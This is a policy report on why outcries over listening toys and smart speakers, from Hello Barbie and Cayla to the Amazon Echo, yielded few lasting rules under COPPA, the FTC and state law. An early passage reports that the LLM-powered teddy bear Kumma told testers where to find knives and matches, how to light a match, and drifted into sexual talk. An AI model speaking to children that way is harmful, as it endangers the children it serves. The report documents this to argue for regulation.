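# Why Earlier Consumer-Technology Backlashes Failed to Produce Durable Safety Rules

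## What is a durable safety rule, and who could have made one?

In the 2010s, toy makers and technology companies began to sell household products that listen. Talking dolls such as My Friend Cayla and Hello Barbie picked up a child's speech and used online software to answer it. People also put smart speakers, which wait for a wake word and then send speech to a company's servers, in their kitchens and bedrooms. Both kinds of product met a backlash, meaning a burst of public criticism visible in press coverage, campaigns, formal complaints or political statements. Some of the complaints were serious. In 2017 CloudPets, a brand of connected toy (one that sends or receives data over the internet), leaked more than 820,000 user records and 2.2 million voice recordings. Yet the United States ended the decade with no general safety standard for such devices, and it is puzzling that several outcries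 led to so few general rules.

### What counts as durable

Most backlashes change something, so a useful test has to be fairly strict. A rule counts as durable if it is a binding standard with no expiry date that is still in force, and still enforced, after five years or a change of governing party. A binding standard is a legal requirement on every maker or seller of a class of product. Five years is a somewhat arbitrary threshold, but a law passed last month has not yet faced a budget cut, a court challenge or a hostile new government. A change of party can test a rule sooner, because the new government has had a chance to repeal it or let it lapse. It is too early to judge younger laws, so they do not count as failures.

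Withdrawing a product does not create a durable safety rule. In 2025, researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested a teddy bear called Kumma, which holds open-ended conversations using a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They found that it would explain where to find knives and matches, give step-by-step instructions for lighting a match and drift into sexually explicit talk. The maker pulled the bear and ran a safety audit. OpenAI, which supplied the language model, suspended the developer, and Kumma later returned to the market without those faults. Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, takes this as evidence that public testing can get a product repaired in weeks without a sales ban. It did so for Kumma, but no other toy maker had to change anything, and no new law requires Kumma's maker to keep the repair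 once testers have moved on. Hinduja opposes prohibition but favors enforceable standards.

An order against one company has legal force and can last a long time, but it is too narrow to count as a durable safety rule. The usual form is a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stated conduct, usually for a fixed term. In January 2018 the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices unfair or deceptive business practices, settled its first children's privacy case over connected toys. The electronic toy maker VTech agreed to pay $650,000 and to run a data security program under independent audits for 20 years (FTC, 2018). Twenty years is four times as long as the test requires, but the audits apply only to VTech, not to its competitors.

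A later settlement, with the toy maker Apitor, shows that such settlements enforce an existing rule against one offender and add little to the rule itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) defines "Defendant" as Apitor and its successors and assigns. It set a $500,000 penalty and suspended all of it, on condition that the company's sworn financial statements were true. Much of the rest repeats duties that every company in Apitor's position already had, such as notifying parents and deleting a child's data on request.

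Voluntary codes have the opposite weakness. They can cover a whole industry, but a company that ignores one breaks no law. In 2019 federal safety staff were helping ASTM International, a body that writes technical standards, to draft a guide for connected products. The guide's working definition included children's toys, baby monitors and smart speakers, according to the CPSC's *Status Report on the Internet of Things (IoT) and Consumer Product Safety* (2019). Such a guide could pass the test only if a legislature later turned it into law.

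A binding standard may still expire too soon to be durable. On November 24, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on AI chatbot toys that covers talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). The ban applies to the whole class of product but lapses after five years. This moratorium would become a durable rule only if lawmakers replaced it with something permanent.

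One American law on connected toys, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), passes the test of durability. It governs the online collection of personal data from children under 13. It has no expiry date, it has outlasted several changes of party, and the Apitor case shows that federal officials were still enforcing it in 2025. But Congress passed it long before internet-connected dolls went on sale. A backlash deserves credit for a rule only if it led to that rule, so each case has to be judged on what caused the rule as well as whether the rule lasted.

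### Who had the power to act

COPPA also shows how American law is layered. Congress passed the statute and told the FTC to write detailed regulations under it. The agency's rule took effect in April 2000, and an amended version followed in July 2013. The rule turns a general aim, parental control over children's data, into specific duties. The main one is to get verifiable parental consent, which means permission obtained by a method reasonably likely to show that a parent gave it. Orders like VTech's form a third layer, each applying the same duties to one defendant. The FTC's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide* lists connected toys and smart speakers among the services the rule covers, and gives a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation.

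Outside children's privacy, the FTC relies mostly on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. The FTC (2025) considers a practice deceptive if it involves a material claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It considers a practice unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. According to the complaint against VTech, for example, the company's privacy policy deceptively stated that it would encrypt most of the personal information users submitted, when it encrypted none of it.

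The agency applies this ban company by company. When it has reason to believe that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. The company may contest the charges before an administrative law judge, then before the commissioners, then in a federal appeals court, or it may sign a consent agreement without admitting liability. A company generally does not face a fine for a first breach of the general ban. Civil penalties become available when it violates an order already in force against it or a rule that defined the forbidden practice in advance. COPPA has such a rule, which is why the government could seek money from VTech and Apitor the first time. It generally could not do so with a smart speaker company that mishandled an adult's recordings, because COPPA covers only children's data.

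If the FTC wins a litigated administrative case against one company and issues a final order, it can seek penalties from other companies that engage in the same practice knowing it to be unlawful. It typically proves that knowledge by showing that it had sent them the decision. The FTC cannot do this on the basis of a settlement, because it has not established anything in litigation, and both VTech and Apitor settled. The agency may also write general rules against practices it believes are prevalent, through a procedure that includes hearings and limited cross-examination.

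The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is a less natural author of a safety standard for toys than it first appears, because it has interpreted its task of protecting people from unreasonable risk of injury to mean physical injury. Its 2018 notice for a public hearing, *The Internet of Things and Consumer Product Hazards*, listed fire, burns, shock, tripping or falling, cuts, bruises and exposure to chemicals as hazards that a connected product might create. The agency's remit therefore includes a cooktop that someone switches on remotely, but not what the notice calls "personal data security and privacy issues".

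Campaigners disputed this boundary. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2019) told a House committee that when it raised connected devices with the CPSC, the agency replied that its authority would not generally extend to matters "solely related to consumer privacy or data security". EPIC thought this answer showed a profound lack of understanding of the technology. In June 2018 the FTC's staff restated the FTC's expertise and jurisdiction over the privacy and security of connected devices, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman in *FTC Staff Submits Comment to CPSC on Potential IoT Safety Hazards*. The two agencies therefore agreed on the boundary, and campaigners who wanted a product safety rule for a doll's microphone were sent to the FTC, which works mainly through individual cases.

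By 2019 the line was slightly less clear. In a report, CPSC staff accepted that data security is part of product safety where a failure could hurt somebody, as when an attacker shuts off an elderly person's heating on a bitterly cold day. They also raised, but did not resolve, the case of a device that contributes to an injury without directly causing it, such as a watch whose faulty software leads its wearer into a hazardous area. A toy that explains how to light a match seems similar to that watch, though this is an extrapolation, since the staff did not discuss conversation with devices.

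On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which affects both agencies. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had kept presidents from dismissing commissioners of such agencies at will. Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman Regarding the Supreme Court's Decision*, welcomed the ruling on the ground that officials with executive power answer to the president. The CPSC, which he leads, regained a quorum only on September 8, as it announced in *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). A president who can replace commissioners more easily can also change what they enforce, which makes it harder for any rule that depends on them to survive a change of party.

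States can act without waiting for the federal government. They can pass their own statutes, their attorneys general can sue under state consumer protection law, and COPPA lets them enforce the federal children's privacy rule, which New York has done several times. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes a state statute that will let New York's attorney general sue developers of companion chatbots from January 1, 2027, over a dozen forms of prohibited behavior toward users under 18. Penalties can include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. State law is limited, however, because a state governs only sales and conduct within its borders, and Congress can override state statutes with federal law (preemption).

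### Three different harms

Public anger over listening devices mixed complaints that call for different laws. One was that companies gathered data without permission, which a consent rule addresses directly. According to the FTC's complaint, VTech's Kid Connect app collected personal information from hundreds of thousands of children without giving their parents direct notice or getting verifiable consent.

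Weak security is a separate problem from missing consent, because a stranger can steal a recording that a parent agreed to. In November 2015, VTech learned from a journalist that a hacker had broken into its network and reached information about consumers, including children who used the app. The FTC's case could combine the two complaints because COPPA requires companies to protect children's data as well as to get a parent's consent before collecting it. A legislature can also pass a law on security alone. *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* (Holt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 New York adopted a law on the security of connected baby monitors, separate from its chatbot law.

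A device can also harm children through what it says and how it affects their feelings. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) quotes Hochul giving as a reason for the toy ban that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas". The harm can be less obvious than it was with Kumma. Hinduja describes a study in which University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 young children play with an AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy didn't pick up the words, cheerfully described itself as a happy bot and changed the subject.

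Privacy law does little to control what a toy says to a child. Even if Kumma's maker had done everything COPPA requires, including posting a clear privacy policy, getting a parent's verified permission, storing data securely and deleting it promptly, the bear could still have told the child where to find matches. The FTC's guide includes a similar question from a parent about whether the rule will keep a child away from pornography. The staff answer no, because COPPA concerns the collection, use and disclosure of information and "was not designed to protect children from viewing particular types of content".

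Much of the scholarly advice on connected toys had the same limit. The Regulatory Review's *Can Privacy Regulations Outsmart Smart Toys?* surveys six studies whose proposals center on collecting less data, keeping it for less time, encrypting it, and extending COPPA to more devices. Those were sensible responses to dolls whose main fault was recording children, but Kumma's conversation would still have been legal if Congress had enacted all of them.

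The claim that earlier backlashes failed is therefore a hypothesis, and its strength depends on the place and the harm. It is strongest for US federal law, where no general standard for connected toys or smart speakers followed the outcries of the 2010s. Germany's ban on My Friend Cayla as a surveillance device is harder to reconcile with the claim, and US state laws also complicate it. The claim would be weaker still if existing law turned out to be adequate, because legislatures would not have needed a new rule. COPPA may be adequate for children's data and perhaps for the security of that data, but it does not cover what a toy says to a child or protect adults whose speech a speaker records.

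## What did the outcry over talking and connected toys change?

Complaints about what toys say to children predate internet-connected dolls. In 1992 Mattel sold a talking doll, Teen Talk Barbie, whose lines included "Math class is tough." The American Association of University Women worried that the line would discourage girls and asked for a recall. Mattel called a recall impractical because each doll recited four of 270 possible lines, only 1 percent of dolls had the math line, and the company did not know which ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Barbie Doll Customers Start Talking, Mattel Listens*. It offered instead to exchange any doll that said the line for a Barbie that did not talk. The Los Angeles Times' *Not Only Fun, But P.C. Too* (1992) reported that Mattel soon also changed the computer chip and invited the association to approve any new lines. Shoppers ripped open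 boxes looking for the math dolls, and sales jumped. Mattel said it would continue to decide complaints case by case, so the outcry changed this doll but set no rule for later ones.

The concern about Furby, a furry robot pet, was that it might record what people said. In early December 1998 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, banned the toy from its Maryland headquarters, and the news broke in January. In a "Furby Alert", printed in The Seattle Times' *Spy Agency Gets Ruffled Over Furby* (1999), the agency told staff that a ban on personal recording equipment covered toys "with built-in recorders". One congressional source said officials feared that employees would take their Furbies home and the toys would "start talking classified". Furby's manufacturer said in CBS News' *Talking Toy Or Spy?* that the toy could not record anything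 and that he would gladly have told the NSA so if anyone had asked.

The Furby episode embarrassed the NSA. In January 2024 the agency released more than 60 pages of internal documents, in which employees argue over whether the toy was a threat and managers try to limit the damage from press coverage, according to 404 Media's *These Are the Notorious NSA Furby Documents Showing Spy Agency Freaking Out* (2024). The general prohibition survived, and HeinOnline's *Fur-bidden Tech* (2024) quotes a later NSA statement that bars all recording equipment the agency does not own from its work spaces. The Furby alert had only applied that prohibition to a new object, and the prohibition covers people who enter NSA offices, not toy makers.

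### Hello Barbie

Hello Barbie, which Mattel introduced in 2015, recorded what a child said while holding down the doll's belt buckle. The doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to servers run by ToyTalk, the startup that supplied the software, and answered with one of its prerecorded lines. A parent first had to open a ToyTalk account, and could later use it to play, share or delete the recordings.

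Nearly 45,000 people signed petitions in the spring of 2015 urging Mattel not to release Hello Barbie. In November, the Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood's *Advocates Say “Hell No Barbie” to Stop Mattel from Spying on Kids* (2015) gave parents eight reasons not to buy the doll. Some concerned data, such as the possibility that ToyTalk's employees and unnamed partners would hear what children confided. Several had little to do with privacy law. The campaign thought that scripted conversation would undermine creative play, that a robot could only pretend to empathize, and that even parents should not listen to a child's secret talks with a doll. According to the IAPP's *“Hell No Barbie” Campaign Launched*, Mattel and ToyTalk replied that everyone involved was "prohibited from using the data to advertise to the child", which addressed only part of one objection.

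The security firm Bluebox then found, among other problems, that ToyTalk's servers were vulnerable to Poodle, an encryption flaw that Google researchers had publicized more than a year earlier. ToyTalk patched it but did not say whether it would fix a weakness in the system's digital credentials, Fortune (2015) reported. In January 2016 Somerset Recon's *Hello Barbie Security* listed 14 vulnerabilities, the worst of which let an attacker make unlimited guesses at a customer's password. Most of the vulnerabilities were in ToyTalk's websites and web services, and few were in the doll itself.

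None of these researchers reported that anyone had stolen a child's recordings. *Toys that Listen* (McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier studies had cited Hello Barbie as a leader in security among connected toys. So the doll that drew 45,000 signatures was among the better protected, and the Barbie name and the idea of a listening doll seem to have attracted the protest more than any measured defect did.

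Mattel released Hello Barbie anyway, and no agency ordered it to do anything. The doll carried a certificate from kidSAFE, a private seal program, but Somerset Recon judged the program's security requirements for web services neither strict nor clear. According to the packaging, the app service could be discontinued after October 15, 2018. The doll could not hold a conversation without ToyTalk's servers. Five years after its launch, Hello Barbie was off the market and had led to no new rule.

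### The VTech breach

In the same month as the "Hell No Barbie" campaign, a hacker stole children's data from VTech, a Hong Kong company that sold children's tablets and other electronic learning toys, along with the Kid Connect messaging app. The theft exposed 4.9 million parents' accounts and 6.3 million children's, almost half of them American, according to Tom's Hardware's *EPIC In FTC Complaint*. MIT Technology Review's *Connected Toys Are Raising Complicated New Privacy Questions* puts the number of children at 6.4 million. In 2017, McReynolds and colleagues still repeated an early count of just over 200,000 children, about a thirtieth of the true number. The stolen files included pictures and chat logs, and together they could be used to identify a child and work out where the child lived.

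Senator Edward Markey and Representative Joe Barton questioned VTech about its practices, according to EPIC's *FTC Finally Takes Action on Connected Toys* (2018). VTech fixed the breach and amended its terms of use to warn customers about the risk of data theft, "and that was that", according to *Goldilocks and the Interactive Bear*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The new terms stated that parents bore part of the risk, but did not make the data safer.

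In 2016 another senator, Mark Warner, asked the FTC how it would enforce COPPA now that "conventional household products" could gather and process data. He doubted that Congress had foreseen such products in 1998. The FTC's main response to VTech was the 2018 settlement, which was still in force five years after the breach.

### My Friend Cayla and i-Que

A person could misuse My Friend Cayla or the i-Que robot, both made by Genesis Toys, without breaking into a server. Each was in effect a Bluetooth headset in the shape of a toy, with a microphone and speaker that connected to an app on a nearby phone or tablet. The app used a remote speech-recognition service from Nuance Communications to turn the child's question into text, looked up an answer on Wikipedia or a weather site, and read it out through the toy. Cayla cost about $70 and was labelled on the box as suitable for children aged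 four and up.

In early 2015 Pen Test Partners, a British security consultancy, showed that an outsider could take control of the doll. The British distributor called this "an isolated example carried out by a specialist team", and Genesis said it had fixed the flaws. According to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016), neither statement was true in November 2016. The council had found the same unsecured Bluetooth module in the old doll and in a new model, Party Time Cayla.

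The council had hired a consultancy, Bouvet, to run the tests. Its report, *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016), describes how a stranger only had to open the Bluetooth menu on a phone and tap the toy's name to connect. The connection required no passcode or button press on the toy, which was still accepting new phones half an hour after the testers switched it on. A tester could then call the connected phone from another one to hear the people near the toy and talk to them through it. The only warning was a light in Cayla's necklace that came on when the microphone was live.

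In open space, Bouvet's testers could connect a new phone to the toy from 13 meters away. Through a double-pane window they had to come within about 1 meter, and from behind a concrete wall they could not connect a new phone at all. A phone that had already paired with the toy could connect from 20 meters in the open and easily from behind the wall. *#Toyfail* reported these results as a 15-meter radius within which "anyone" could connect, "somewhat shorter" through concrete. That overstates what a passer-by with an ordinary phone could do on a first attempt, although Bouvet did not try more powerful equipment. The flaw was real, and a physical pairing button would have fixed it. Hello Barbie had a comparable safeguard, since its microphone worked only while someone pressed a button.

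Besides the Bluetooth link, the council objected to the toys' data policies and content. The toys' privacy policy allowed Genesis to target advertising using personal information, and Nuance's policy allowed that company to share voice data with unnamed third parties. Cayla's stock phrases praised Disney films, and the company behind the app had a licensing agreement with Disney. The Norwegian app also blocked the words for "homosexual" and "atheism" but not those for "heterosexual" or "Christianity". In the tests, files that looked like voice recordings went to an internet address in Burlington, Massachusetts, where Nuance has its main offices. Genesis did not appear to receive any. The case has no count of stolen records to compare with VTech's. The closest measure of scale in *#Toyfail* is the number of Android downloads of the Norwegian Cayla app, which was between 10,000 and 50,000.

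On December 6, 2016, EPIC and three other American groups took the findings to the FTC. Their complaint alleged that Genesis and Nuance had collected children's voices without proper parental consent, and that the undisclosed Disney lines deceived the parents who bought the doll. Genesis did not respond to Roberts's request for comment for *Privacy Groups Claim These Popular Dolls Spy on Kids* (2016). The FTC promised to "carefully review" the complaint, EPIC (2017) reported in January, and Markey began asking Genesis and Nuance about their data practices.

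After that, the American process largely stopped, at least in public. In June 2017 the FTC told Warner that its new guidance applied to connected toys but that its rules prevented it from revealing whether it had opened an investigation into Genesis, according to Internet & Technology Law. In July, according to BBB National Programs' *CARU Refers Genesis Toys, Maker of Cayla ‘Connected’ Doll, to FTC* (2017), the advertising industry's watchdog for children's marketing referred the matter to the FTC because the company had given no substantive reply to its questions. The FTC had by then held the campaigners' complaint for seven months. In December EPIC (2017) and its allies again asked the FTC to act. No public case against Genesis followed.

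Shops moved faster, but unevenly. Cayla disappeared from stores in Belgium and the Netherlands on the day the findings came out, while a large Danish chain was still selling it on December 9, according to DataEthics.eu's *Connected toys violate European consumer law* (2016). In the United States, Target and Toys "R" Us stopped selling the toys. Walmart said it would too, but the toys were on its website in fall 2017 until the consumer group U.S. PIRG drew attention to Cayla. Amazon took no action despite repeated requests, as the Consumer Federation of America (2017) complained that December.

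### The German ban

Germany was the exception. On February 17, 2017, about ten weeks after the Norwegian findings, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecommunications and other networks, announced that Cayla was illegal there under section 90 of the Telecommunications Act, which bans hidden surveillance devices. The section covers an object if it is made to look like something else or disguised as an everyday item, and if this or the way it works makes it particularly suitable for secretly intercepting private speech or taking pictures (Bundesnetzagentur, 2017). Cayla met both conditions because it was a doll with a concealed microphone and a radio link.

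The section prohibits possession, manufacture, distribution and import as well as sale, according to *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?*, a note by the law firm CMS, so families who owned a Cayla technically possessed an illegal transmitter. The regulator said it planned no proceedings against parents, did not want retailers' lists of buyers, and trusted parents to make the doll safe themselves. It added that criminal liability was a matter for prosecutors.

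The Norwegian Consumer Council's *German doll ban illustrates flaws in product safety regulation* (2017) welcomed the ban but regretted its legal basis. European toy safety law covered dangers such as choking, flammability and chemicals but did not require digital security, so the German regulator used an espionage provision that could expose unwitting owners to fines of up to €25,000. Cayla was still on sale in Norway at the time, even though the council had exposed it.

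The criticism has merit because Section 90 targets disguise and secret listening, and poor security is only one way a toy can violate it. The law might allow a device with an equally insecure Bluetooth link if its microphone were obvious, yet prohibit a well-encrypted doll with a hidden one. But the law did reach beyond one product. In November the Bundesnetzagentur (2017) prohibited the sale of children's watches that let parents listen in unnoticed, after finding that some parents had used them to eavesdrop on teachers during lessons.

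The German provision does well on durability. It applies to everyone, it has no expiry date, and Germany kept the prohibition when it moved its telecommunications privacy rules into a separate statute in December 2021. The backlash over Cayla produced a new use of this law, but the law itself already existed, much as the NSA's ban on recorders predated Furby.

### CloudPets and the official warnings

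Eleven days after the German announcement, news broke of a breach at Spiral Toys, the maker of CloudPets. These stuffed animals played voice messages that a parent or grandparent had recorded in a phone app, and the child could record a reply. Lifshitz's *Smart toys* gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The company had left a customer database on the internet with no password or firewall. The database held email addresses and passwords for more than 800,000 customers, along with data that could help an intruder retrieve more than two million voice messages between children and their relatives.

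Victor Gevers, a security researcher, found the vulnerability. Starting on December 31, 2016, he tried several times to warn the company, including through its customer support portal, but got no answer. At least two hackers copied the data, deleted it from the server and left a note demanding a ransom. Troy Hunt, who runs a website that tells people whether their accounts have appeared in a breach, received copies of the stolen records and made the story public. Customers' passwords offered little protection, because the app accepted single-letter passwords and the company's tutorial suggested "qwe".

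Spiral Toys at first denied that anyone had taken voice recordings and called the problem "minimal". It said it had learned of the flaw only on February 22, a date that Lifshitz finds unlikely given Gevers's attempts. On February 28 it sent California's attorney general the breach notice that state law required. The toys stayed on sale for more than a year. Amazon, Walmart and Target dropped them in June 2018, after the Mozilla Foundation publicized new research into their security. The FTC brought no public case against Spiral Toys, and five years after the breach, it had led to neither an order against the company nor a new federal standard.

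The response in Congress was a letter from Senator Bill Nelson, who sent Spiral Toys ten questions on March 7, 2017, and asked for answers by March 23. Nelson was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, whose minority staff had published a report on connected toys in December 2016. The report advised manufacturers to build security in from the start and urged the FTC to watch the market. In July 2017 the FBI issued a public notice that told parents about the risks of toys with microphones and cameras and suggested that they research a toy before buying it. Both documents gave sensible advice, but neither required toy makers to do anything. The FBI's notice also left the research to parents, who were not in a good position to do it.

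### What children and parents understood

*Toys that Listen* gives some idea of why. In August 2016, McReynolds and colleagues at the University of Washington interviewed nine parent-child pairs in the Seattle area. The children, aged between six and ten, each played with Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino, a plastic dinosaur that used IBM's Watson system to answer open-ended questions. The researchers watched each parent and child together, then questioned them in separate rooms.

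Most of the nine children did not understand that the toy kept a record their parents could hear. Six thought a parent had to be nearby to hear what they said to it. Asked whether they would tell the toy a secret, four said no, two said yes and three said maybe. Both who said yes knew that the toy remembered things. When a mother told her six-year-old that his conversations with Barbie would end up on the computer, he replied, "That's pretty scary."

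The parents worried about recording when the researchers raised it, and none would have shared a recording on social media. Yet every parent let ToyTalk record their child by pressing a large orange button marked "I give permission" in the company's setup email. They hardly glanced at it, and none remarked on the wording. One later found the setting that revoked permission, and within a minute the doll her child was playing with stopped working.

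Nine families from one city are not a representative sample of American parents, and the researchers acknowledge that their opening questions may have prompted people to talk about privacy. Parents may also click more readily in a university study than at home. Still, the finding casts doubt on COPPA's reliance on parental permission as the main safeguard. In MIT Technology Review's article, former FTC commissioner Julie Brill pointed out a practical problem as well: a toy cannot lawfully record a visiting playmate until that child's own parents have consented, and no toy on the market had a good way to ask them.

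### Did the toys fail before lawmakers could act?

For each of the six episodes, the table shows which of four possible outcomes followed: a change to the product or its sale, an order against one company, a voluntary code, or a binding standard.

| Case | Product changed or withdrawn | Order against one company | Voluntary code | Binding standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teen Talk Barbie (1992) | Mattel replaced the chip and offered exchanges | None | None | None |
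| Furby (1998–99) | No | None | None | None for toys; the NSA applied a workplace rule |
| Hello Barbie (2015) | ToyTalk patched some flaws; the doll later left the market | None | Existing private seal, no new code | None |
| VTech (2015) | VTech fixed the breach and rewrote its terms | FTC settlement, 2018 | None | None |
| Cayla and i-Que (2016–17) | Several retailers stopped sales | None in the US | Industry watchdog got no substantive reply | None new; Germany applied an existing law to Cayla |
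| CloudPets (2017–18) | Large retailers stopped sales in 2018 | None | None | None |

One explanation for the empty last column is that the toys flopped or vanished before lawmakers acted, leaving nothing to regulate. Hello Barbie's Amazon reviews offer some support for this. When McReynolds and colleagues checked, 57 percent of the doll's 101 reviews gave it one star and 20 percent gave it five. Dino, on sale at the same time, had five stars in 59 percent of its 73 reviews. Many of Hello Barbie's unhappy buyers complained about setup and charging. Reviews are a poor substitute for sales figures, but these suggest that the doll had problems the privacy campaign did not cause.

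The idea that products disappeared before legislators could act fits the timing of the other cases poorly. Pen Test Partners exposed Cayla's flaw in early 2015, Norwegian toy stores were still promoting the doll in their 2016 Christmas catalogs, and Amazon was still selling it at the end of 2017. Legislators therefore had nearly three years to act while the doll was on sale. VTech stayed in business after its breach, and Teen Talk Barbie sold better because of the controversy. Congress had also noticed the problems, since Markey, Barton, Warner and Nelson all wrote letters. California passed a general security law for connected devices in September 2018, three months after the big retailers had dropped CloudPets, so a law could still pass after a notorious product disappeared.

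The campaigners' demands may explain more. The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood wanted Mattel to keep one doll off the market and parents not to buy it. In its complaint, EPIC asked the FTC to enforce existing law, as part of an international effort to get Cayla and i-Que off the market. Withdrawal from sale could satisfy much of the American demand, so when Target and Toys "R" Us pulled toys from their shelves, the American campaigners won part of what they wanted without a vote in any legislature. The Norwegian Consumer Council used the same evidence to call for Europe-wide rules on the digital safety of products, which withdrawal from sale could not provide.

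The commercial failure of Hello Barbie and CloudPets probably reduced some of the pressure for regulation, but it cannot fully explain the lack of a federal standard. Smart speakers, which are also listening devices, sold in the tens of millions and stayed on sale without drawing one.

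## What came of the smart speaker scandals?

Ownership of smart speakers kept growing through the years of bad publicity. Edison Research's annual survey, *The Infinite Dial*, found that 18 percent of Americans aged 12 and over owned one in early 2018, 23 percent in 2019, 27 percent in 2020 and 33 percent in 2021. Legislators in at least two states drafted bills while the scandals were recent, and one got as far as a governor's desk.

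### How a speaker decides to record

The Amazon Echo, which runs the voice assistant Alexa, works much like its rivals. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1262 (Cunningham)* (2022), an analysis of a smart speaker bill, the device continuously records short snippets of sound and checks them for the wake word. When it finds a match, its light ring turns blue and it starts sending audio to Amazon's servers. Software there interprets the command and carries it out, sometimes by passing an order to another company, such as a pizzeria. By default, Amazon then kept the recording and a written transcript until the customer deleted them. Workers transcribed and annotated some of the recordings to help the software understand speech better.

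Smart speakers fairly often mistake other sounds for their wake word. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), researchers played television shows, news and other audio to 11 smart speakers and used light sensors on the speakers' indicators to detect when they woke. Two reviewers separately examined each case and excluded any in which the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" or "Amazonian", had occurred, which left hundreds of false triggers. Some passed only the check inside the speaker, while others also passed a second check on the company's servers. The second check prevents unwanted replies but does less to protect privacy, because a server can reject a sound only after the speaker has sent it. Some manufacturers also left rejected triggers out of the history they showed owners.

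### A nursery speaker and a misdirected message

The first main episode involved Aristotle, a Mattel hub for children's bedrooms that never reached a home. Mattel showed the device, which had a Wi-Fi camera, a microphone, a speaker and a light, in January 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that the company pitched it as a way for parents to "protect, develop, and nurture" their children. In July, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, which had fought Hello Barbie two years earlier, started a petition that read, according to MediaPost, "Aristotle isn't a nanny, it's an intruder." Senator Markey and Representative Barton also wrote to Mattel, warning that the device could build a detailed profile of a child.

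Mattel canceled Aristotle in early October. Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood's *Advocates Commend Mattel For Scrapping “Aristotle” AI Device For Babies & Children* (2017) credits the protest, noting that the announcement came two days after campaigners sent in more than 20,000 signatures (press reports put the number at 15,000). Mattel attributed the decision to a review by its new technology chief, who had arrived in July and found that the device did not fit the company's strategy. Both accounts could be true. Mattel also had a commercial reason for caution. Hello Barbie had sold poorly at launch after bad reviews, many of which mentioned privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mattel scraps Aristotle, a kid-focused AI device* (2017).

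Other companies could still sell devices with microphones for nurseries, and in spring 2018 Amazon launched a children's edition of its small Echo speaker.

In May 2018, a false trigger of an Amazon Echo became national news. A woman in Portland, Oregon, told a local television station that one of her husband's employees, in Seattle, had received an audio file of the couple discussing hardwood floors. The employee called to say someone must have hacked their devices, the Associated Press reported in ABC13's *Amazon* (2018). Amazon confirmed that the Echo had sent the file.

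Amazon's explanation, which Mother Jones (2018) printed in full, described four mistakes. The Echo woke because a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa". It then mistook some of the talk that followed for a request to send a message, and asked aloud, "To whom?" It matched more background talk to a name in the customer's contact list and asked the couple to confirm the name. Finally, it mistook something they said for "right". The two spoken questions were meant as safeguards, but they could work only if someone in the room was paying attention to the speaker. Amazon said it was looking at ways to make such an event even less likely, but did not name any. In WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*, the woman said she was "never plugging that device in again".

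### The people who listened

The Portland recording reached someone outside the conversation by accident, but in April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of employees and contractors around the world whose job included listening to Alexa recordings. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's account, the reviewers used an internal chat room to share clips that amused or disturbed them. Two workers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Two employees in Romania asked for guidance about such cases and learned that Amazon did not consider it its job to interfere. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that some reviewers could use location data to work out a customer's home address.

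Amazon replied that its staff annotated only "an extremely small sample" of recordings, according to ITPro's *Tech giants oppose bill to outlaw unauthorised IoT device recordings*. Even a small share of a very large number of recordings can include many conversations. Customers could opt out of having their recordings used to develop new features, but reviewers might still hear those recordings.

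Similar reports about Amazon's rivals followed in July. The Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand clips from a contractor who transcribed speech for Google, and judged that 153 had been recorded without anyone saying the wake phrase. The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, often because Siri, Apple's assistant, had activated by mistake. People might have tolerated either human review or accidental recording alone, but these stories involved both. A contractor who hears an owner ask for the weather learns little, whereas a false trigger can record anything said in the room.

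In the same month, Senator Chris Coons asked Amazon how long it kept what Alexa recorded. The company's answer showed that some records of a conversation could remain even after a customer deleted the audio.

### Which changes lasted?

All three companies changed their practices within months, though no new law required it. Apple suspended human review in early August 2019, apologized at the end of the month and said it would keep audio only from people who opted in. Google paused its reviews and then asked users to confirm they wanted to take part. Amazon let customers opt out of human review and introduced a spoken command to delete recordings. Amazon's default was therefore less protective, because customers who did nothing stayed in the program.

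Apple's change has lasted. In January 2025 the company said it still kept no Siri audio unless the user had opted in.

Amazon's most protective setting lasted about four years. Some Echo owners could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" from 2021, which made the speaker process commands itself, according to SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*. In March 2025 Amazon emailed the people who used the setting to say it would end on March 28. The company said its new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its servers, KIRO 7 reported. It moved those customers to "Don't Save Recordings", a setting that sends audio to Amazon, which deletes it after handling the request, according to The Washington Times (2025). *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) notes that they also lost Alexa's ability to recognize individual voices.

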